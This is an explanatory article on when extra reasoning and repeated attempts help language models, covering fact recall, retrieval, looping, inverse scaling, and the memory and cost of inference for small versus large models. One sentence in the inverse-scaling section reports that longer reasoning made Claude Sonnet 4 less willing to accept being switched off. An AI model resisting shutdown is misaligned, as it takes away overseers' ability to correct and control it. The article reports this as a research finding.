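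Recalling related facts helped further. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model only the related facts from its own reasoning, after removing any that stated the answer. It answered correctly again, while filler of the same length didn't help. The same approach worked across both sets of questions.

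But the model can recall things that are false. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26% when at least one was wrong. Much of that difference arises because the model recalls more false facts on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the researchers checked the facts with web search, and someone with web search can look up the answer directly.

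These gains are consistent with the theorem, because the model already held the information, but they are usually modest. In 30 comparisons of the same model with and without thinking, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, about as much as a 40% increase in parameters would bring, with results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure.

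Training may improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall. For very small models, however, missing facts matter more than poor recall. Even with perfect recall, Gemma 3 1B could answer questions about only around 15% of the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test.

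### Looking facts up

The practical remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then take the fact from those passages instead of from its weights. By the 2N rule, an 8B model processing 10,000 tokens of search results uses about as much compute as an 80B model generating a 1,000-token answer.

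Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. With search, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy didn't change when the model used almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. The extra compute helped with search because the model could use it to find and compare evidence. GPT-5 mini is smaller than GPT-5, but OpenAI doesn't publish its size, so an open 8B model might not do as well.

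Even with search and more compute, GPT-5 mini failed to answer almost half the questions. One of them asks for the title of an animated film from the 1980s, given that the author of a 2023 article about it shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. The model has to decide what to search for first and recognize when separate clues fit together, and background knowledge helps with both.

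A model also has to detect that it needs to search, and it may fail to if its reasoning has already produced a false date. Calderon and colleagues add that stored knowledge makes a model faster and more fluent, and lets it combine facts from different contexts. Retrieval works best when the question makes clear what information is missing, and helps less when a good answer depends on a connection the model has no reason to look for.

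### Questions about images

Test-time compute has a similar limit on perception tasks. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* tested nine ways of using extra inference on models that read images. The table shows results for the Qwen3-VL family on WeMath (mathematics with pictures), LogicVista (visual logic) and RealWorldQA (mainly spatial perception). Each cell gives the scores for a direct answer, one chain of thought, and a vote over several chains.

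| Model | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 35.5 / 55.9 / 64.3 | 32.6 / 38.0 / 46.9 | 65.1 / 60.7 / 64.3 |
| 4B | 58.2 / 71.6 / 74.3 | 40.9 / 57.6 / 63.0 | 71.8 / 69.8 / 72.6 |
| 8B | 57.8 / 74.4 / 76.9 | 40.6 / 55.1 / 61.6 | 69.5 / 72.0 / 72.7 |
| 32B | 66.0 / 79.4 / 80.4 | 44.4 / 66.5 / 68.8 | 77.3 / 74.6 / 77.9 |

The paper finds that, overall, small models gain the most. This is true on WeMath, where voting added 29 points for the 2B model and 14 for the 32B, but on LogicVista the 32B model gained the most, with 24 points.

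On RealWorldQA, a chain of thought lowered the score of every model in the table except the 8B, while voting roughly restored the score or raised it slightly. Having a model repeatedly revise its answer lowered scores far more in the older Qwen2.5-VL family. The 7B model fell from 70.2 to 48.0 and the 72B model from 69.7 to 49.7, so the problem affects large models too.

One likely cause is that the models attend less to the image as they write and rely more on their own text. They take in most of the visual information early, so a mistake in the first description can carry through to the answer. Removing the image from the model's memory after about 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy.

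The image remains available throughout, unlike a fact that training never stored, so a model trained to keep checking it might avoid some of these losses. GPT-5.2 still sometimes did worse with extra inference, but the problem was less pronounced than in the open models.

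## When longer reasoning lowers accuracy or never ends

A longer chain of thought can also do harm on problems that the model is able to solve. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "overthinking" for both wasted tokens and lost accuracy, but it helps to separate three failures:

- **Overthinking** is spending tokens after the model has found its answer. This wastes compute, though the answer may still be right.
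- **Looping** is repeating the same text until the budget runs out, often without ever giving an answer.
- **Inverse scaling** is a fall in accuracy as the amount of reasoning rises.

Overthinking can turn into looping. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows a reasoning chain in which the model reaches the correct answer, 49, and then keeps confirming it without stopping.

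### Tokens spent after the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every point where a chain reached a possible answer. Depending on the model, between 17% and 48% of the tokens came after the first possible answer, and these later tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models checked more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

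The training examples are part of the cause. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after anywhere from the first to the sixth possible answer, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on the solutions with the most checking than on those with the least, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The models' answers also got longer, so a developer who trains for this accuracy tends to get a model that checks more too.

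A current example is Inkling-2-Mini, a Thinking Machines model that uses 3.4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. According to Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026), Inkling-2-Mini uses 74% more tokens than average on the benchmarks run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It used 778 tokens to reason about a simple counting program, in which it miscounted one example, recounted it, and drafted the whole program before writing it out again. A version that Caveman retrained to skip such checks planned the program in 48 tokens, and both programs passed the tests.

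### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models answer each 2024 and 2025 AIME problem 20 times at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and smaller ones looped more. The 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32B version in 37%.

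Distilled models can also loop far more than their teachers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the teacher that generated its training examples. The teacher is about 20 times larger, so this comparison can't separate the effects of distillation and size. But the gap does show that the student learned its teacher's behavior imperfectly, because a perfect copy would loop no more than the teacher.

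Pipis and colleagues explain how imperfect learning can produce a loop. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student can't tell the right step from four other plausible ones, so it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most likely choice. At temperature zero the student always makes that choice, so it keeps returning to the same point and restating the fact. A small network trained on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers reached its goal only 5.5% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 20% for random guessing.

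The network also looped in a version of the puzzle where no step was hard to learn. It had to try five paths in any order, but it slightly favored the same one or two every time and kept going back to them. OpenThinker3-1.5B similarly reached a contradiction on an AIME problem, started again and repeated the same mistake several times. A model also becomes more confident in a phrase each time it writes it, which makes further repetition more likely.

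Raising the temperature stops most loops, which is why many developers recommend it, but the student still gives the right step too little probability. In a version of the first puzzle whose training examples also explored wrong paths, the student's answers at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Improving the training examples may work better. When the examples for the second puzzle favored paths not yet tried, the loops disappeared even at temperature zero.

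### How small errors add up

A chain can also go wrong simply because it has many steps. If each step is right with probability p and any mistake spoils the result, a chain of n steps is right with probability p^n. For 1,000 steps:

- at 99.9% per step, 0.999^1000 = 37%
- at 99.95% per step, 0.9995^1000 = 61%

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that a model with per-step accuracy p can finish a task of ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps half the time. That is about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 1,386 at 99.95%, so a large model that makes half as many mistakes per step can handle tasks twice as long.

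If the model corrects half of its own mistakes, the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% per step, and accuracy rises from 37% to 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, accuracy reaches 90%. But if it corrects half and also spoils one correct step in 2,000 while checking, the error rate returns to about 0.1% and accuracy to 37%.

The formula also assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that the rate can change during a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total, one word per turn, without any reasoning text. Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when they put wrong totals into the earlier turns. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were no longer affected by earlier wrong totals. But the models didn't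 see their reasoning from previous turns, so this doesn't show that a mistake within one long chain of reasoning is harmless.

Models can stay reliable over a long chain of very simple steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of 128 plain if-then deductions. All five instruction-tuned models got every chain right, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons at length, got 70% of them right.

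### Larger problems and larger models

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy falls as problems grow, using five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string had an even number of ones, and looked up items in a list. Each task had 100 random problems at every size, from 2 to 500 items. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially:

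- accuracy ≈ floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, and ν sets how quickly accuracy falls towards its floor. The value of ν was 26 for the 1.5B model and 364 for the 70B model. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6.

This limits how much repeated attempts can help a small model. If accuracy starts at 100% and falls towards zero, these values imply that the 1.5B model adds 100 numbers correctly 2.3% of the time and the 70B model 76% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the small model would need about 60 attempts to match the large model's accuracy, which takes slightly more compute than one equally long answer from the large model. For 200 numbers, it would need about 1,700 attempts, or 36 times the large model's compute.

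Correct answers used more tokens on larger problems, but their length showed no consistent change with model size. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models gave shorter answers, but they counted wrong answers as well as correct ones. Smaller models failed to finish more often than larger ones. On large bracket problems, where a random guess is right half the time, the smaller models scored close to zero because they often gave no answer.

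### Small models made worse by long examples

Training a small model on long chains of reasoning can make it less accurate. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. With 8,000 examples, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy fell from 24% to about 6%. With 220,000, it recovered only to 15%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45% at first, but passed its original score with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000.

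Luo and colleagues think the models pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After 8,000 training examples, the share of Qwen answers that rechecked or reconsidered earlier work rose from under 5% to about 75%. On simple arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. They attribute the drop to mistakes that accumulate in longer answers, but they didn't vary length separately from training, so the training may also have damaged the models' arithmetic directly.

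Looping may explain part of the loss. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition caused more than 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5B model trained on 1,000 long solutions. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models tend to gain more from short solutions, while large models gain more from long ones. Long solutions can still suit small models if there are enough of them. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on far more than 1,000, and Hariri and colleagues note that these models beat the small models DeepSeek tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

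### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models got worse as they reasoned for longer. One is a trivial question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of code added. The answer is always two. To compare different amounts of reasoning, the researchers either asked the model for a particular amount or let it answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length.

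When questions included irrelevant probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, however this was measured. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the ranked answers. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. The models often identified the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently to use everything in the question. When a question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, they often tried to solve the puzzle instead.

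More reasoning also made Claude Opus 4 worse at predicting students' grades from their habits. It relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, but gave more weight to sleep and stress when it had a larger reasoning budget. Showing it several students with their real grades largely fixed this. Extra reasoning can also change answers to safety questions. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%.

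Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose such failures. On four ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

### Do hard questions explain the decline?

Models write longer answers to hard questions and get more of them wrong, so long answers can look worse even if length does no harm. Graphs of accuracy against budget have a similar problem when they include only the chains still running. Suppose six of eight running chains have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If four of those six then finish, only two of the remaining four are right, and accuracy on the graph falls to 50% even though no answer has changed.

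Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated the two effects by following the same chains over time. Every 512 tokens, they copied each chain and prompted the copy for an answer while the original continued. On MATH-500, accuracy among a 1.5B model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The loss of successful chains that finished early lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while improved answers in the chains that continued raised it by 8.5. In all six models they tested, every drop in accuracy among unfinished chains was caused by the change in which chains remained.

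The 1.5B model lost accuracy when it kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer. Across four continuations from each of 379 such points, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems caused most of the losses.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared shorter and longer answers from the same model to the same question, using only pairs that followed the same plan. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer answers were less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), but the correlation almost disappeared when the plan was the same. On MATH-500, the longer answer was 1.9 points more accurate for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 points less accurate for 13 other reasoning models. Where extra text helped, it usually contained checks, while restating or elaborating made no difference.

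Comparing answers to the same question doesn't always show whether length lowers accuracy, because an attempt that runs into trouble also gets longer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. Length mattered little on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved. The drop for very long answers may come from attempts that were already going wrong. That could also explain the drop in Gema and colleagues' ranked answers, but not in their tests with assigned budgets, where Claude Opus 4 did worse on the same questions when given a larger budget. The objection is therefore mostly right for ordinary mathematics, but it doesn't explain the decline on questions with distractors.

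### Which models gain from longer reasoning

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long answers from eight open models on AIME problems and GPQA Diamond. They say the models range from 7B to 235B, but the eight they list include the 671B DeepSeek-R1 and none smaller than 32B. To limit the effect of difficulty, they split the problems into an easier and a harder half and used only problems that had both short and long answers. The table shows what percentage of answers were correct.

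| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| DAPO-32B | 80 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92 | 62 | 33 | 34 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90 | 52 | 51 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 47 | 22 | 12 | 6 |

Agarwal and colleagues call the first three models "short-horizon", because shorter answers are at least as good at both levels of difficulty. They call the next three "long-horizon", because longer answers do better on hard problems. Only Qwen3-32B gains much from longer answers, though, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B qualifies as long-horizon by a single percentage point. The researchers suggest that the reinforcement learning method determines which group a model falls into, but they didn't train models to test this.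 The last two models are instruction-tuned and have no special training in reasoning.

### Stopping early, shortening answers and voting

Early stopping mainly saves tokens. Kang and colleagues' method, which stops once a few plausible answers have appeared, used 24.5% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even a perfect rule, which uses the correct answer to stop each chain at its best point, would raise accuracy by only 1.8 points for a 1.5B model and 2.5 for a 7B model, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the 1.5B model both improved accuracy and used fewer tokens.

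Stopping a model's reasoning at the wrong moment can lower its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into reasoning chains that had already reached the right answer. The model was right 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning.

Developers can also train a model to write less. At the highest effort setting, Caveman's version of Inkling-2-Mini used 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens across nine benchmarks, and its accuracy was 100.5% of the original's. At low effort, it used 26.4% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell to 95.6% of the original's, so some of the tokens it cut at that setting had been useful. Penalizing excess length during training can also improve results slightly. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound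 peaked at 77.1% with such a penalty and 76.5% without it. *To Think or Not to Think* suggests applying length control mainly to questions the model can solve only some of the time, because length matters most for those questions.

Choosing the shortest of several answers works for some models and fails badly for others. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests with eight attempts per problem, QwQ-32B solved 45 of 60 AIME problems this way and 49 by majority vote, while Qwen3-32B solved 24 with the shortest answer and 51 by majority vote. The method also saves less compute than they report. Their figure of 10,400 tokens per problem for QwQ-32B, compared with 106,000 for a full vote, appears to leave out the seven unfinished attempts. If all eight run until the shortest one finishes, at about 9,600 tokens, the total is about 77,000.

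Agarwal and colleagues recommend majority voting for all three groups of models when there is enough compute for many attempts. Voting also limits the damage from looping, since an attempt that never finishes isn't counted. PaCoRe and QED-Nano get a similar benefit by replacing one very long chain with rounds of shorter ones. But voting can't always make up for unreliable steps. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, it only slightly increased the number of steps models could complete.

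## What heavy inference costs in memory, time and money

Extra attempts need the fewest resources when the answers are short and a test can check them. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared different sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba programming model. For each task, the 7B version wrote eight programs in parallel and the 32B version wrote one. The system ran the eight programs on tests that a user could have seen and, from the programs that passed, chose the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average. Hidden tests then determined whether the chosen program was right.

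| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed of 7B relative to 32B | Energy saved by 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times | 6.7 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

The lead on LiveCodeBench is less than one problem out of 175, so the 7B model tied on two benchmarks and won on two. Its weights (the stored parameters) take up 15.2 GB, compared with 65.5 GB for the 32B model. With the serving software running, the two models used totals of 21.6 GB and 73.0 GB, respectively.

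Someone short of memory could also compress the larger model. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the 32B model to 19.3 GB, small enough for a 24 GB graphics card, and changed its single-attempt scores by at most 0.7 points. The larger model also benefits from repeated attempts. With 50 attempts each, the uncompressed 32B model beat the 7B on every benchmark except HumanEval+.

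### Why the first extra attempts are almost free

To write one token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. For Qwen3-8B, which has 8.19 billion parameters of two bytes each, that is 16.4 GB. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the relevant speeds for the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip. It reads 3.35 terabytes per second and performs 989.5 trillion operations per second. One token therefore takes:

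- reading the weights: 16.4 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 4.9 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 16.4 billion FLOP ÷ 989.5 trillion per second = 0.017 milliseconds

When the model works on a single attempt, the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If it works on several attempts in parallel, the chip can read the weights once and add a token to each attempt. By a simple calculation, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 295 attempts.

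In practice, the time starts to rise much sooner. On MBPP+, four attempts by the 7B model took 1.35 times as long as one, and eight took 1.73 times as long. But four attempts gave 83% of the improvement that 50 attempts gave, and eight gave 93%.

The idle capacity mainly helps someone who has a computer to themselves. A data-center chip that serves many customers already works on many texts at once, so extra attempts for one customer take capacity from the others.

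Galanti and colleagues measured the speeds in the table on an Nvidia B200, a data-center chip with far more arithmetic capacity than memory speed. They also tested two Apple computers with 64 GB of memory, one with an M3 Max chip and the other with an M5 Pro. The 7B model needed two to four attempts to match one attempt by the 14B version, but was still 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast. The 3B model was at least twice as fast on the two benchmarks where four attempts were enough. On LiveCodeBench it needed 16 attempts, which took 1.9 times as long as the 14B model's single attempt on the M3 Max and 1.5 times as long on the M5 Pro.

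The break-even point also depends on the chip. Compressing a 27B model to about one bit per parameter shrinks it from 54.7 GB to 3.8 GB. On the M3 Max, four attempts with the compressed model took 15% to 20% longer than one attempt with the original, but on the M5 Pro they were about 1.6 times as fast.

All these results depend on good tests. When a 4-bit version of the 7B model wrote its own tests, it needed 50 attempts to come within 3.2 points of the 32B model on every benchmark. On BigCodeBench it scored 53.5%, compared with 67.9% using the supplied tests, largely because correct and incorrect programs often gave the same results on the tests it wrote.

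### The memory that each attempt needs

Parallel attempts share the weights, but each needs its own key-value cache. For every token, each layer of the model stores a key and a value for each of its key-value heads, the parts that look back at earlier text. For a model with 36 layers and 8 such heads of width 128, storing numbers in two bytes, one token takes:

- 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes

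Qwen3-8B, the model on which PaCoRe-8B was built, has this layout. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers and 8 key-value heads. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives a width of 128 and 73,728 stored numbers per token, which comes to the same total at two bytes each.

| Attempts held at once | Tokens in each | Key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 1.2 GB |
| 1 | 50,000 | 7.4 GB |
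| 8 | 50,000 | 59 GB |
| 32 | 50,000 | 236 GB |

Generating eight short programs at once adds little to the memory needed for the weights, but generating 32 long chains of thought at once brings the total to 252 GB. That is more than the weights of a 120B model take up at 16 bits, and it exceeds the memory of a single H100 (80 GB) or B200 (192 GB). Running the chains in smaller groups reduces the memory needed but takes longer.

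A large cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read an attempt's whole cache to write its next token. Once the attempts contain about 111,000 tokens in total, the chip reads more cache than weights at every step. With 32 attempts, that happens after about 3,500 tokens each. Singh calculates a similar figure, 3,800, for Llama 3 8B. At 50,000 tokens each, the caches are 14 times the size of the weights, and running more attempts together saves little time because they can't share a cache.

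One remedy is to discard most of the cache as the text grows. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) tested this with an 8B reasoning model on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With the full cache, the card held only two attempts of 16,000 tokens and generated 39.7 tokens per second in total. With the cache limited to 1,024 tokens per attempt, it held eight and generated 219 tokens per second. With the smaller cache, the model loses direct access to most of its earlier reasoning, which could lower its accuracy on long problems.

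### Counting memory as well as arithmetic

To correct the bias towards small models in FLOP counts, *Kinetics* adds the time spent reading the cache, converted into the number of operations the chip could have done in that time:

- cost = FLOP + (operations per byte read) × (bytes of cache read)

On a B200, the conversion factor is about 280 operations per byte. The formula leaves out the weights because, on a busy server, each read of them serves many users. Both the number of cache reads and the size of each read grow with the length of the answer, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the memory traffic.

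The key-value (KV) cache affects small models most because theirs isn't much smaller than a large model's. Qwen3-4B has half the parameters of Qwen3-8B but stores as much for each token. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18%. If only FLOPs are counted, a 4B model can generate 24,000 tokens with the resources a 14B model uses to generate 8,000. If cache reads are also counted, it can generate only about 9,000.

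On the 2024 AIME problems, it was best to use a limited budget on a larger Qwen3 model, up to about 14B parameters, before using it on longer reasoning or more attempts. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this threshold was about 7B. Accounting for memory in this choice reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The resource figures are calculated for a B200 GPU, not measured on a working server, and the results for repeated attempts assume a perfect verifier.

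The paper also notes that its conclusions may not apply to someone running a model on their own computer. With only a few attempts in parallel, the chip spends most of its time reading weights, and smaller models have fewer to read. This explains why Galanti and colleagues got such good results from a 7B model. Their attempts were also short, so the caches stayed small.

In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) later studied how to use a fixed amount of memory, and found a much lower threshold. They tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on the 2025 AIME. When the weights took less than about 4.2 GB, the size of a 4B model at 8 bits, a larger model was a better use of memory than more tokens. A 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens, for example, beat a 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000. Above 4.2 GB, longer reasoning was better, and majority voting over several attempts also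 became worthwhile. The threshold is lower partly because Kim and colleagues count the memory a model occupies, while *Kinetics* counts how often the chip reads it.

Compressing the weights helps less in mathematics than in the programming tests. Kim and colleagues found that 4-bit weights were usually a poor use of memory on AIME problems, where an 8B model at 8 bits beat a 14B model at 4 bits. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 4 bits generally worked best.

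Sparse attention can remove much of the small models' disadvantage. The model still stores the whole cache but reads only the parts that seem most relevant to the next token. In *Kinetics*, a practical version reached the same accuracy on AIME with 8.6 times fewer resources, and a theoretical version made models of 4B and below competitive again over a wider range of budgets. Sparse attention saves time but not memory, so it wouldn't help fit 32 long attempts on one chip.

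### One contest problem on three kinds of hardware

In Hu and colleagues' results, PaCoRe-8B matched GPT-5 on the HMMT contest using about 1.8 million tokens per problem, 112 times GPT-5's 16,000. Going by parameters alone, the small model needed less computation only if GPT-5 uses more than roughly 900 billion parameters for each token (112 × 8 billion).

To break even with PaCoRe-8B on computation, GPT-5 would have to use about 900 billion parameters per token, far more than other recent models do. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's size, but Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters per token. If GPT-5 also used 41 billion, PaCoRe-8B took about 22 times as much computation. PaCoRe-8B's medium setting scored almost as well with about half as many tokens, which lowers the break-even point to about 430 billion active parameters.

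The time PaCoRe takes depends mostly on memory capacity and bandwidth. Its 37 chains, run in rounds of 32, four and one, average about 48,500 tokens each. If arithmetic were the only limit, an H100 could generate them all in less than a minute. But the chip can hold only eight chains at once, and it has to read the weights and caches again for every new token. Even at full memory bandwidth, generating all 37 chains takes about 56 minutes.

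Real systems don't quite reach full memory speed. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that an 8B model on eight H200 chips used about 85% of it. At that rate, an H100 needs about 65 minutes for one problem, which costs about $3.80 at the $3.49 hourly rental price listed in Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* (2026). *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 per hour, with a market median near $3.39.

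Amazon rents eight H100s for $47.76 per hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Each chip can run four of the first 32 chains, which shortens the first round to about nine minutes. The second round uses only four chips and the last only one, leaving the rest idle. The whole problem takes about 20 minutes and costs about $16. Running many problems together could fill the idle chips and lower the cost to about $6 per problem.

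Splitting a single reasoning chain across several chips doesn't speed it up much. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, found that a 14B model ran only 1.7 times as fast on four chips as on one, and a 1.5B model ran more slowly on several chips than on one.

On an RTX 4090, the weights and one 50,000-token cache fill almost all the memory. At the rate measured in *ReasonAlloc* for two shorter attempts, the problem would take 12.6 hours. Better software might shorten this, but the card would still need about ten hours because it reads only about one terabyte per second from memory. At its rated 450 watts, the card would use up to 5.7 kilowatt-hours in 12.6 hours, which would cost about a dollar at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

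The next table compares these estimates with the price of using a hosted model through its API. The figures for GPT-6 assume that it also writes 16,000 tokens, since no one has published its token count for this contest.

| Setup | Time per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| PaCoRe-8B on an RTX 4090 the user already owns | about 10 to 13 hours | up to $1 of electricity |
| PaCoRe-8B on one rented H100 | about 65 minutes | $3.80 |
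| PaCoRe-8B on eight rented H100s | about 20 minutes | $16 |
| GPT-5, 16,000 tokens | – | $0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 16,000 tokens | – | $0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 16,000 tokens | – | $0.80 |

The GPT-5 price of $10 per million output tokens comes from *OpenAI API Pricing*, a third-party list. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On these figures, GPT-5 costs less than the electricity for running PaCoRe-8B at home. The small model's tokens would have to cost less than 9 cents per million to match GPT-5's 16 cents.

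Some hosted models are cheaper still. According to Yotta Labs (2026), GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens. Even if it wrote as many tokens as PaCoRe-8B, it would cost about 90 cents, less than a quarter of the cost of renting an H100. GPT-6 Luna may not solve the same problems, but its price shows how hard it is for one customer with a rented chip to compete with a provider that keeps its hardware busy.

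Recent price changes have made renting GPUs less attractive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Sol launched at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the small model needs no extra tokens

A smaller model can save a lot of computation if it doesn't have to write more than the larger one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) compares Inkling with Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters for each token. Both models have a setting for how long they reason. The company ran each from minimal to very high effort and plotted accuracy against FLOP per answer, calculated with the 2N rule.

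With the same number of FLOP, Inkling-Small can generate about 3.4 times as many tokens as Inkling. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored higher than Inkling at every level of compute, with a best score of 31.6% against 29.7%. On longer tasks, it often outperformed Inkling with fewer tokens. The table shows three tests, two of which use Elo ratings (higher is better).

| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling | Inkling's FLOP relative to Inkling-Small's |
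|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1269 with 23,000 tokens | 1238 with 28,600 tokens | 4.2 times |
| AA-Briefcase | 917 with 29,000 tokens | 839 with 52,200 tokens | 6.1 times |
| τ³-Banking | 15.5% with 5,100 tokens | 23.7% with 8,400 tokens | 5.6 times |

Extra inference therefore doesn't explain why the smaller model won. Thinking Machines Lab started training it later, with a better mix of data and an improved method. An earlier version learned partly from Inkling, and the company then trained it for two more weeks with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Inkling still has broader knowledge and better factual accuracy.

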